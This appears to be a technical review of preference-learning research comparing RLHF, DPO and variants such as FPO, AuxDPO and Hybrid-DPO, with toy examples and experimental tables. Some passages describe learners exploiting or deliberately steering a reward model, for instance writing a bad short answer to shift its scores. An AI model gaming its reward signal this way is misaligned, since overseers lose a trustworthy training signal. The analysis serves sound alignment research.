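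They begin with a simplified setting in which annotators give each response a number, its true utility $U(x, y)$, and the reward model minimises squared error. The steering bonus is then

$$\bar g^\top I(x, y) = \big(U(x, y) - r(x, y)\big) \cdot \bar g^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\phi r(x, y)$$

Suppose the reward model includes an additive constant that training doesn't penalise. The last factor then equals 1 for every response, so the effective reward is $U$ itself. This happens because least squares with a free constant makes the average prediction equal the average true value on the training data. Here the training data are the learner's own responses, so a learner that maximises its average score after refitting also maximises its average true utility, and the self-correcting description is exactly right.

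Comparisons don't provide the same guarantee, because an additive constant cancels when the reward model subtracts one score from another. Suppose half the prompts ask how long to boil an egg and half ask for a full explanation of how eggs set. For the explanation, a page is better than a line by 1. For the boiling question, a paragraph is worse than a line by 0.1 and a page is worse by 1. The reward model again adds $w$ per increase in length, and the reference model always writes lines. The learner writes a page for the explanation, and for the boiling question it has three options:

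| Answer to the boiling question | Refitted $w$ | Average score after refitting | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Paragraph | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Page | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the exact steering term and no KL penalty, the learner writes the paragraph, although annotators like it less than the line. The paragraph gives the reward model some evidence against length, but the learner loses less on the explanation as a result than it gains on the boiling question. Foresight still prevents the worst outcome, because standard RLHF would start from a positive $w$ and write pages for both prompts.

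The bonus can reward bad answers. Suppose the reward model overrates a terrible one-line answer, and training on that answer would lower its scores for short answers in general. This may also raise its scores for long answers, in which case a learner that mostly writes long answers gains from having written the terrible short one. In the formula, this is the case where $r$ is greater than $U$ and the last factor is negative.

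### Practical corrections

Nobody can compute the exact term for a language model, so Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds an approximate steering bonus to the ordinary reward with an adjustable weight. Their "relaxed" version replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, replaces the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient for the response itself, and uses the current reward model without waiting for it to converge. Under squared error the bonus becomes

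$$-\big(r(x, y) - U(x, y)\big)\, \big\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x, y) \big\rVert^2$$

Suppose the reward model gives an answer a reward of 1.3, but the answer's true utility is 0.8. If the gradient's squared length is 2 and the weight is 0.1, the correction lowers the reward to 1.2. Since a squared length can't be negative, the relaxed version always lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. It removes the incentive to write bait like the terrible one-line answer. The relaxed version therefore corrects errors more reliably than the game-theoretic term it approximates. For comparisons, the error $r - U$ becomes the predicted preference rate minus the true one, and a product of the gradients for both responses replaces the squared length.

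The relaxed version needs the true utility, or the true preference rate, for each response it scores. If those were available for every response, there would be little need for a reward model. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from the reward model's last update, using

$$r_{\phi_t}(x, y) - r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x, y)$$

in the squared-error setting. If retraining has just lowered a response's score from 1.3 to 1.1, the method assumes that the response is still overrated and subtracts something proportional to 0.2. This follows from the mathematics when the reward model has just taken a small training step on that same response. For a new response, the change in score may come from faulty generalisation, and the correction would then amplify the fault.

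### Simulations

In the simplest simulation, a response is a list of 50 numbers. Its true utility is highest when the first three are 2 and the rest are zero. The reward model is a weighted sum of all 50. Standard RLHF moved the other 47 numbers away from zero, and true utility fell. Relaxed FPO ended close to the peak.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the relaxed correction contains $U$, and the learner in the simulation optimizes it directly. With the paper's settings, the learner's objective at the peak gives true utility a weight of 1.2 and the reward model's score a weight of −0.2, apart from a penalty on large numbers. A learner with that objective would find the peak with almost any reward model.

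The accompanying analysis better explains why standard RLHF fails. In an idealised version, the reward model is a weighted sum, and the best response to it points in the same direction as its weights. The reward model then trains only on responses in that direction, so retraining can change the length of its weight vector but not the direction. Gauthier and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the step sizes and the utility, the process settles beyond the best point along its starting direction. The learner never produces a response from which the reward model could learn a better direction. One could also describe this as a lack of exploration, the problem that optimism bonuses address.

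A further simulation represented each response as 10 numbers and used a neural network with two layers of 32 units as the reward model. Over 4,000 rounds, standard RLHF moved towards the best response and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO converged to it. The results held across five random seeds, but the correction again used the true utility.

### The TruthfulQA test

The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In every round the learner wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens. The method chose one of them, annotation compared it with an answer from a frozen model, and both the reward model and the learner trained on the result. Standard RLHF chose the answer with the highest reward, and FPO chose the answer with the highest corrected reward. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained learners' answers to the 817 questions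 of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relaxed FPO against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The relaxed version leads by a large margin, but it also received more feedback. It queried the simulated annotator, or oracle, about all eight candidates, while standard RLHF got a label only for the answer it had chosen. A fair comparison would also include a learner that simply picks the candidate the oracle prefers.

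The oracle was also an odd stand-in for human judgement. It was a frozen copy of the same Llama model, and it scored each answer by the average log-probability it gave the answer's tokens. It therefore favoured answers that were likely under the starting model, whether or not they were true. Relaxed FPO may have won partly because it stayed closer to the starting model, an effect that a stronger KL penalty would also have. Gauthier and colleagues compare the three trained learners only with one another, so the results don't show whether any of them improved on the starting model.

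Some of the advantage may also come from refusals. In one of the paper's examples, relaxed FPO says it can't provide information on vaccines that modify DNA, while standard RLHF correctly replies that no common vaccine does so. The judge was instructed to penalise confident false statements, which favours a learner that declines to answer. All three learners scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

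The lookahead version is the fairer test because it chooses answers without the oracle's help. It won 54.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties. If the two learners were equally good, the probability of a lead at least this large would be about 3% on a one-sided test and about 6% on a two-sided test. Both figures account for variation among questions but not among training runs, and each method had only one run. The error estimate worked well in that run, matching the sign of the true error for 93% of candidates. The correction changed the method's answer in 224 of the 500 rounds.

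The whole experiment took about ten hours on a laptop, so it is easy to repeat, but it provides little evidence about models hundreds of times larger with reward models trained in full. Gauthier and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

### When the reward model has a unique best reply

The split into a policy term and a steering term assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. This means the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, so it has a single lowest point that moves smoothly as the learner changes. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points along one run of their neural-network simulation, and the assumption failed at all of them.

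They also compared the relaxed correction with one that uses the inverse of $H$, and the updates pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. This gives some support for dropping $H$. But where the loss isn't convex, the formula with $H^{-1}$ no longer describes how the refitted reward model would respond, so the check compares one approximation with another. In the language-model experiment, they trained only the reward model's final layer, which avoids the worst of this problem because the loss is then convex. However, they updated that layer with only one small step every four rounds, far less than the full refit the theory assumes.

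### Better reward models and more data

If the reward model could reproduce the true utility exactly and had enough data to do so, the error $r - U$ would be zero for every response. The learner's choices would then have no effect on the refitted parameters, and the steering term would vanish. The case for foresight is therefore strongest when the reward model can't represent what people want. Ackermann and colleagues' importance weights also assume this limitation, but they adapt the reward model to the learner's current responses and don't change the learner's objective.

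The ablations in Gauthier and colleagues support this. Standard RLHF ended far from the best response when the reward model had two layers of 32 units, but with two layers of 256 units the collapse largely disappeared without any steering term. Raising the number of recent responses stored from 1 to 500 made no consistent difference. But when the reward model continued training on all the data collected since the start, standard RLHF came close to the optimum even with the small network. A developer who can train a larger reward model and keeps all the old data may have little to gain from FPO.

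Wolf and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a four-round study of RLHF with language models. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Increasing the reward model's size from 70 million to 160 million parameters improved results, most of all for methods that combined reward models from several rounds.

They also tested where the learner should start in each round. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's learner, a learner that had already exploited the reward model usually failed to recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous learner and its own starting point gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Restarting limits the damage in a way the theory of steering doesn't cover. The exploitative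 responses still enter the dataset, where annotators can mark them down, but the next learner doesn't inherit the tendency to write them. However, restarting also discards the previous round's progress.

### Stable and optimal reward models

Wolf and colleagues connect iterated RLHF with performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a traffic forecast can change the traffic, because drivers who see it may take another road. In RLHF, a reward model changes the learner, and therefore the responses that the reward model needs to score accurately.

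This theory distinguishes two goals. A reward model is performatively stable if training a learner on it, collecting new comparisons and refitting gives back the same reward model. It is performatively optimal if no other reward model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it brings about. Repeated retraining, as in standard iterated RLHF, can at best settle on a stable reward model. *PARL* and *SAIL* aim for an optimal one.

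Neither stability nor optimality implies good answers. In the egg example with one prompt, $w = 0.5$ is both stable and optimal when the learner simply maximises the reward, because it predicts the labels on pages as well as possible. The learner still writes pages when annotators would prefer a paragraph. Wolf and colleagues' claim that a stable reward model would not be overoptimised holds only for the responses the learner currently writes.

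Retraining may not converge. The standard theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally violates the last condition, because a slight change in rewards can produce a very different optimal learner. How different depends on the strength of the KL penalty. If the reference model gives the line and the page equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, moving $w$ from −0.02 to 0.02 raises the odds of a page over a line from 0.67 to 1.49. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the value in their experiments, the same change would take the optimal learner from almost always writing the line to almost never writing it.

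## What the learner can represent and where it starts

If a separate reward model is too small, a developer can train a larger one without changing the learner. This isn't possible in DPO, because the learner serves as its own reward model. DPO can express preferences only through the implicit rewards $s_\theta(x, y)$, so any limit on the learner's probabilities also limits what it can learn from the comparisons. The learner may have too few parameters to fit the annotators' preferences. It also starts as a copy of the reference model, which may rank the rejected response above the preferred one in many of the recorded pairs.

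### A learner with one dial

The proof that RLHF and DPO share a target lets the learner assign any probabilities at all. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what happens otherwise. With unlimited labels, DPO picks the parameters that minimise

$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x, y, y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

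where $n$ counts how often the dataset compares the two responses and $p_\theta$ is the preference rate that the implicit rewards predict. If the learner can't match every true rate, an error on a common pair costs more than an error on a rare one, and the counts decide which preferences the learner gets wrong.

Their example has three responses and a single parameter, $\theta$. Suppose the possible answers to the egg question are a precise line with a true score of 2, a vague paragraph with a score of 0, and a full page with a score of 1. The learner gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $1$ and $e^{\theta}$, so raising $\theta$ shifts probability toward longer answers. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where each answer has a probability of one third.

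No setting of the dial fits all the preferences. Annotators prefer both the line and the page to the paragraph, but raising the page's odds against the paragraph lowers the line's odds by the same factor. Suppose 50 of every 60 comparisons are between the page and the paragraph, and each of the other two pairs gets 5. Annotators prefer the page to the paragraph 73% of the time, and the learner can reflect this only by turning the dial up. With $\beta = 1$, DPO settles at $\theta = 0.40$. The page becomes the most likely answer, and the line, which is the best answer, becomes the least likely. Training therefore lowers the average true score from 1.00 to 0.90.

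More labels wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact preference rates. A weaker KL penalty makes the error worse, because DPO fixes the product $\beta\theta$ at 0.40. At $\beta = 0.1$, the learner writes the page 98% of the time. IPO errs in the same direction, but less, with $\theta = 0.10$.

If all three pairs are equally common, DPO turns the dial the right way, to −0.43. It turns the dial the wrong way when page–paragraph pairs make up more than about 65% of the data and the other two pairs share the rest equally. A sampler produces the 50–5–5 mix if it writes the line just under 5% of the time and otherwise writes the page and the paragraph equally often. For an unrestricted learner, the choice of sampler made no difference to the final model, but here it determines which answer the model prefers. This happens even though the reference model covers every answer well,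 giving each a probability of one third.

The example requires a sampler that differs from the reference model, or a developer who filters the pairs. If the uniform reference model had written the answers, the pairs would have been equally common. The gradient formulas in Shi and colleagues suggest that the choice of sampler matters beyond this example. When the reference model is the sampler and the gaps between true scores are small, the first DPO update points in the same direction as the RLHF update, whatever the learner's limits. The danger is greatest when the preference data comes from other models.

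### Why RLHF behaves differently

A reward model with a separate score for each answer recovers 2, 0 and 1 from the same lopsided data. The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the dial setting that earns the learner the most, and it weights each answer by how often the learner writes it. For small movements, the best setting is

$$\theta \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

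where $f$ is the direction in which the dial pushes each answer (−1 for the line, 0 for the paragraph, 1 for the page), and the covariance and variance are over the reference model's responses. This gives $-0.5$ at $\beta = 1$, towards the line. The number of times annotators compared each pair doesn't appear. With many parameters, the same expression becomes what reinforcement learning researchers call a natural gradient step.

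With accurate scores, RLHF also can't lower the average reward below its starting value, since leaving the learner unchanged is always an option and incurs no KL penalty. But this protection comes from the second network, the reward model. If the reward model could score only length, it would fit the same slope of 0.40 to these comparisons, and RLHF would produce the same policy as DPO.

### Adding variables to DPO

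Gopalan and colleagues repair DPO by exploiting the fact that many different rewards lead a limited learner to the same RLHF update. In the example, adding any amount to the scores of both the line and the page leaves the covariance with length unchanged. Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response an adjustable offset $\delta$ and puts $s_\theta(x, y) + \delta(x, y)$ in the DPO loss in place of $s_\theta(x, y)$. The offsets must satisfy

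$$\mathbb{E}_{x;\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

which restricts them to changes that RLHF would ignore. An offset of 1.5 for the line and the page, together with $\theta = -0.5$, gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Every preference rate now fits, so the pair counts no longer matter. After training, the developer discards the offsets and keeps the learner.

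| Method ($\beta = 1$) | $\theta$ | Line | Paragraph | Page | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 50–5–5 mix | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal mix | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either mix | −0.50 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true scores | −1.00 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.42 |

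AuxDPO moves only half as far as the exact RLHF optimum because its guarantee relies on the small-movement formula and so holds only for large $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, AuxDPO and the optimum agree to within about 5%, but the line's probability rises only from 33% to 35%.

The condition on the offsets raises a further difficulty in large models because it is one equation for each parameter of the learner. UltraFeedback, the main training set, has about 340,000 pairs and thus 680,000 offsets, while an 8-billion-parameter learner imposes 8 billion equations on them. Unless the gradients of different responses are linearly dependent, the only exact solution on the recorded responses is $\delta = 0$, which is ordinary DPO. For large models, the implementation replaces the condition with a penalty on each batch, limits every offset to between −1 and 1, and adds a term that favours larger offsets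 so that they don't vanish. These choices may explain part of the gains in a way that the theory doesn't cover.

The gains are large. The table shows the percentage change from the starting model in how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher probability. "Same" means training used part of the benchmark's data, and "other" means it used UltraFeedback.

| Model | Benchmark | DPO, same | AuxDPO, same | DPO, other | AuxDPO, other |
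| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B also answered the MMLU-Pro questions itself, which is closer to how people use a model. The starting model got 25.4% right. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1% right with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

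An ablation with 20 random seeds trained only some of the learner's layers. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only the last layer, or a small adapter inside it, could change, as expected if the learner's limits caused the difference. It often stayed ahead when more of the model was trained. The experiments did not compare AuxDPO with RLHF, the method whose result it is supposed to recover. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the eight processors, compared with 29 GiB or less for DPO, so it partly loses one of DPO's main attractions.

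### Which method wins depends on which model is too small

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods more generally. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measure success by the RLHF objective under the true scores. Their results depend on whether the reward model can represent those scores and whether the learner can represent the target:

| Reward model | Learner | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
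| Adequate | Adequate | Tie: both reach the target |
| Adequate | Too limited | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes strictly better; online DPO may not close the gap |
| Too limited | Adequate | DPO does at least as well, sometimes strictly better |
| Too limited | Too limited, with the same range of scores | Tie; online DPO can beat both |
| Too limited | Too limited, but more flexible than the reward model | Either can win |
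| Too limited, but more flexible than the learner | Too limited | Either can win |

Their case of RLHF winning is close to the egg example. The line and the page each score 1, the paragraph scores 0, and the length dial is the same. When all pairs are equally common, the comparisons that favour the page over the paragraph push the dial up, and those that favour the line push it down equally hard. DPO therefore stays at the reference model for every $\beta$ and still writes the paragraph a third of the time. RLHF moves the dial toward one end, since either end eliminates the paragraph, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it almost always writes one of the two good answers. The gap disappears when $\beta$ is above one third, because the KL penalty then keeps RLHF at the reference model too.

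Gopalan and colleagues object that this example depends on a symmetric reward and that DPO only fails to improve in it. Their own example shows that DPO can make the learner worse. In the symmetric example, DPO does better than RLHF if the reward model is restricted instead of the learner. A reward model that can score answers only by length gives them all the same score, so RLHF learns nothing, whereas DPO reaches the target.

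The row in which only the learner is too limited may be the most realistic of the unequal cases, because a learner has a harder job than a reward model of the same size. The reward model judges a finished answer, but the learner has to choose the first word before the rest exists. Its target for that word depends on a value that averages over everything the reference model might write next:

$$q^*(\text{word}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*/\beta}\big]$$

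Suppose answers that open with "Six" always score 1, while those that open with "Well" score 2 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 1$ the values are 1 and 0.49, so the target shifts towards "Six". With $\beta = 0.1$ they are 1 and 1.77, so it shifts towards "Well". A reward model has to represent only the scores 0, 1 and 2, but the learner has to represent how the reference model tends to continue after each opening. The direction of the shift also depends on the penalty $\beta$.

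Shi and colleagues tested the table's predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on safety prompts, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the learner by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the learner was limited. It lost when only the reward model was limited, and it also lost when both were, presumably because their reward model was weaker than the learner. The results fit the theory, but in the RLHF runs with an adequate reward model, that model was the classifier itself, not one learned from comparisons.

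They also cite earlier studies in support, but not always convincingly. For example, they attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. But Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO also beat PPO when PPO trained on the true reward, so something else must have contributed.

### A simple reward and limited data

The two methods can differ even when both models are adequate, if labels are scarce. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the answer has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this by favouring solutions that use few features. DPO can't, because its score for the first token has to include the value of what may follow, which mixes in all the other features. Up to constants and slowly growing terms, the squared errors in the predicted score gaps satisfy

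$$\text{reward model} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO} \gtrsim \frac{d}{n}$$

With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, and 100,000 comparisons, the formulas give at most 0.03 for the reward model and at least 0.1 for DPO.

But the bound for DPO shrinks faster. Above roughly 1.1 million comparisons, it drops below the bound for the reward model, and the theorem no longer establishes a difference between the methods. The reward model's advantage is therefore limited to small datasets with simple rewards. In a test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

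### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines the ranking accuracy of trained models, which is how often they give the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the other one. This differs from the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward, which measures only how often the preferred response has gained more probability than the other relative to the reference model.

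The open models of the time did poorly at ranking preference pairs. On comparisons from AlpacaFarm, Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, both trained with DPO, ranked 42% of pairs correctly, and Llama 2 7B Chat, trained with RLHF, ranked 40% correctly. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised these figures only to 53% or 54%. Chen and colleagues calculated that, without the length correction, perfect training would have brought all three models to a median of about 99% over a range of penalty strengths. That ceiling is probably too high, since the calculation treats a unanimous vote as a near-certain preference.

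The DPO loss shows why reversals are rare. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the losing response exceeds that for the winner. The learner ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta c}\big)$$

In the earlier example, the short egg answer had a log-probability of −12 and the egg-timer paragraph −60. If annotators had preferred the paragraph, $c$ would be 48. To close this gap with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair would have to fall from 0.69 to 0.008, where DPO predicts that annotators choose the paragraph 99.2% of the time. But if they choose it 73% of the time, DPO reaches its optimum after closing only 10 of the 48 units.

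Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mainly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Substantial corrections came only after the model had begun to overfit.

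A model can have low ranking accuracy and still give good answers. In the egg example, the paragraph's low probability mostly reflects its length, and the model may often give the same advice in other words. Chen and colleagues don't recommend using ranking accuracy to test quality. When they tracked a Pythia model during DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

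### Premature satisfaction

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, trace the same problem to the size of DPO's updates. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the learner's log-probability for the winner minus that for the loser, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same quantity for the reference model. DPO scales its update on the pair by $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}))$. Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$. The learner still makes the loser 2.7 times as probable as the winner, but DPO scales the update by only 0.12 because $\Delta_\theta$ is 2 higher than $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. They call this early weakening of the update premature satisfaction.

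A better reference model reduces the problem without removing it. Even with a reference model that had already gone through preference training, about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback had a negative $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss with

$$\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\}$$

so a reference model that favours the wrong response counts as neutral. (They shorten the name to HyPO, but the method is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO.) In the example the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.73. When the reference model already favours the winner, nothing changes.

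Whether the satisfaction is premature depends on the target. Suppose annotators prefer the first of two responses 73% of the time, and $\beta = 1$. Under DPO, that response should gain 1 in log-odds over the reference model, so a learner that has gained 2 has gone too far and the small weight is correct. DPO's optimum leaves the preferred response 7.4 times less probable than the other, while Hybrid-DPO's optimum makes it more probable. Hybrid-DPO therefore moves part of the way towards the target that Yun and colleagues defend, and has some of that target's problems with long responses.

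With Llama-3-8B and identical settings, the change raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%, and Hybrid-DPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons. Training took about the same time. The main experiments add two further changes, a reference model already trained with SimPO, and a requirement that the winner lead by an extra margin. SimPO is a method that does without a reference model in its loss. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

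| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO with both additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3 8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3 8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The additions account for nearly half of Hybrid-DPO's gain over DPO. Averaged over the two Llama models and over raw and length-controlled win rates, DPO scores 32.1%, Hybrid-DPO with only the clipping 36.8%, and the full version 41.0%. SimPO, which drops the reference model, averages 36.5%, about the same as clipping alone. For the Mistral instruct model, the full version's lead over SimPO shrinks from 7.9 points in raw win rate to 0.5 after the correction for length.

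Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a risk with noisy labels. DPO tends not to reverse the reference model's ranking of a pair, which is a safeguard when that ranking is right and the label is wrong. Hybrid-DPO removes this safeguard.

### Are large models flexible enough?

A defender of DPO can reply that one-parameter learners reveal little about networks with billions of parameters. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, grants that the method is sound for an infinitely expressive model, and a language model might be close enough to one. The equation count behind AuxDPO supports this reply. A learner with 8 billion parameters and 680,000 recorded responses can probably adjust the implicit reward of each response almost independently, so common and rare pairs in the training data would not conflict.

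But a learner that can fit the recorded pairs may still be unable to represent the target, which assigns a probability to every possible response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that this can happen even when the reward is a simple pass-or-fail check. For some ordinary language models and some simple checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can reproduce the original model's distribution over the answers that pass. Checking a finished puzzle may be easy, but a model that writes the solution from left to right has to compute at every step how likely the text so far is to lead to a valid solution. This limit also applies to RLHF's learner, though RLHF at least looks for the best model that the learner can represent.

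A learner that is only slightly less flexible than it needs to be can still have a large error. DPO selects the learner that best fits the preference data, which may not be the one closest to the target. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the two can be far apart unless the loss worsens roughly in proportion to the distance from the target, and it leaves a full theory of such cases to future work.

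Training in practice also uses only part of the network's flexibility. Developers often make a single pass over the data, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments, models stopped improving on validation data with most of their wrongly ranked pairs still uncorrected. After one pass, a model that could in principle fit every pair may behave like a much more limited one, and the common pairs will then have influenced it most.

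The reply therefore weakens the argument from parameter counts but doesn't resolve the concern about pair frequencies. Gopalan and colleagues vary those frequencies only in the three-response example. A direct test would train the same large model several times on the same pairs and labels, repeating some kinds of pair more often in each run. It would then check whether DPO's preferences shift more than an RLHF learner's. If DPO's preferences barely moved, the reversal in the egg example would matter little in practice.

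## Does the loss matter, or the choice of responses?

The dispute over pair frequencies is part of a larger one, in which some critics want to rewrite the loss and others want to keep it but change which responses annotators compare. Experimenters can separate the effects of these remedies by changing only the loss or only the responses.

If the loss is at fault, a revised loss should beat DPO on the same recorded pairs. If the responses are at fault, DPO should improve when trained on responses the learner writes, and no revised loss should do as well on the old pairs, as Kim and colleagues' lower bound for offline methods implies. If the defence of the standard objectives is right, neither change should matter much when labels are plentiful and the learner is flexible enough. Both groups of critics could also be partly right, since a new loss might help only when the responses are poor.

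### Comparisons that change both

Many well-known comparisons can't test these predictions because they change the loss and the responses at once. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods on a wide variety of datasets and evaluations. It also varied the reward model and the prompts that PPO trains on, which separates several influences, but switching from DPO to PPO still changes both the loss and the responses. The same is true of Rafailov and colleagues' tests of DPO against PPO, and of Yun and colleagues' comparison of methods with and without a reward model, which found a 23-point gap. *SAIL* adds new responses and a new gradient term together.

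*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) tries to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether online training is needed. It groups on-policy sampling with the "negative gradient", the part of a loss that pushes losing responses down, because both lead to mode-seeking objectives, which concentrate probability on a few good responses. Changing the data and changing the loss may therefore partly substitute for each other. Online methods, which train on fresh responses, have a clear advantage when the reward model's highest-scoring responses are outside the recorded data, but may have none when the data already include them.

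### The same loss with different responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training of T5 models with 770 million parameters. They simulated human preferences with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they used to relabel four public datasets. The offline learner trained on the relabelled pairs. For the online learner, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label the learner's own responses, so the online learner had no extra information about the simulated preferences.

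At equal KL divergence from the supervised model, the online learner generally won more comparisons. Its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, with the largest leads on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. Uneven tuning probably didn't cause the online learner's lead, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline learner and only one for the online learner.

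They then saved every pair from the online run and trained another learner on them in random order. In the original order, this procedure reproduces the online run. With the order shuffled, the new learner did little better than the ordinary offline one, except on chat data, where it came close to the online learner. Light shuffling did no harm. The benefit of online training apparently came from seeing responses at about the stage when the learner would have written them. Coverage can't explain the effect of shuffling, which leaves the pairs and labels unchanged. With learners of up to 11 billion parameters, however, the shuffled data came closer to matching online training on two of three tasks, so coverage may explain more of the gap in larger models.

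Training on better responses didn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues had the finished online learner write both responses in each pair, and the 11-billion-parameter model labelled them. An offline learner trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the supervised model, although the responses were far better than its own. Pairs worked better when the supervised model had written at least one of the responses.

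The offline learners did well at classification, the task their loss trains, picking the preferred response in 60–70% of the recorded pairs. The online learners scored below 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. This weakens some of the evidence for revised losses, including most of AuxDPO's reported gains, which are measured by a similar kind of accuracy.

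Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with DPO in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They begin with a version of the standard defence, in which RLHF and DPO give the same model, even with few labels and poor coverage, if the reward model and the learner can express the same set of scores and training finds the exact optimum. (With a reference model, the proof also requires realizability.) A reward model fitted to a dataset also can't contain more information about the annotators than the dataset does. On this argument, having the reward model label new responses should gain nothing.

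To check, they trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. The reward model started from the same supervised model as the learner and trained on the original preference pairs. The supervised model then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. They ran DPO on either the original pairs or the new ones, with the same hyperparameters and number of updates. Training on the new pairs raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the preference dataset.

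They call this online DPO, but they sampled only once, before training, so the data were on-policy only at the start. Besides having a different author, the new pairs had labels from a reward model, and each consisted of the best and worst of 25 summaries, which are likely to differ more in quality than two random ones.

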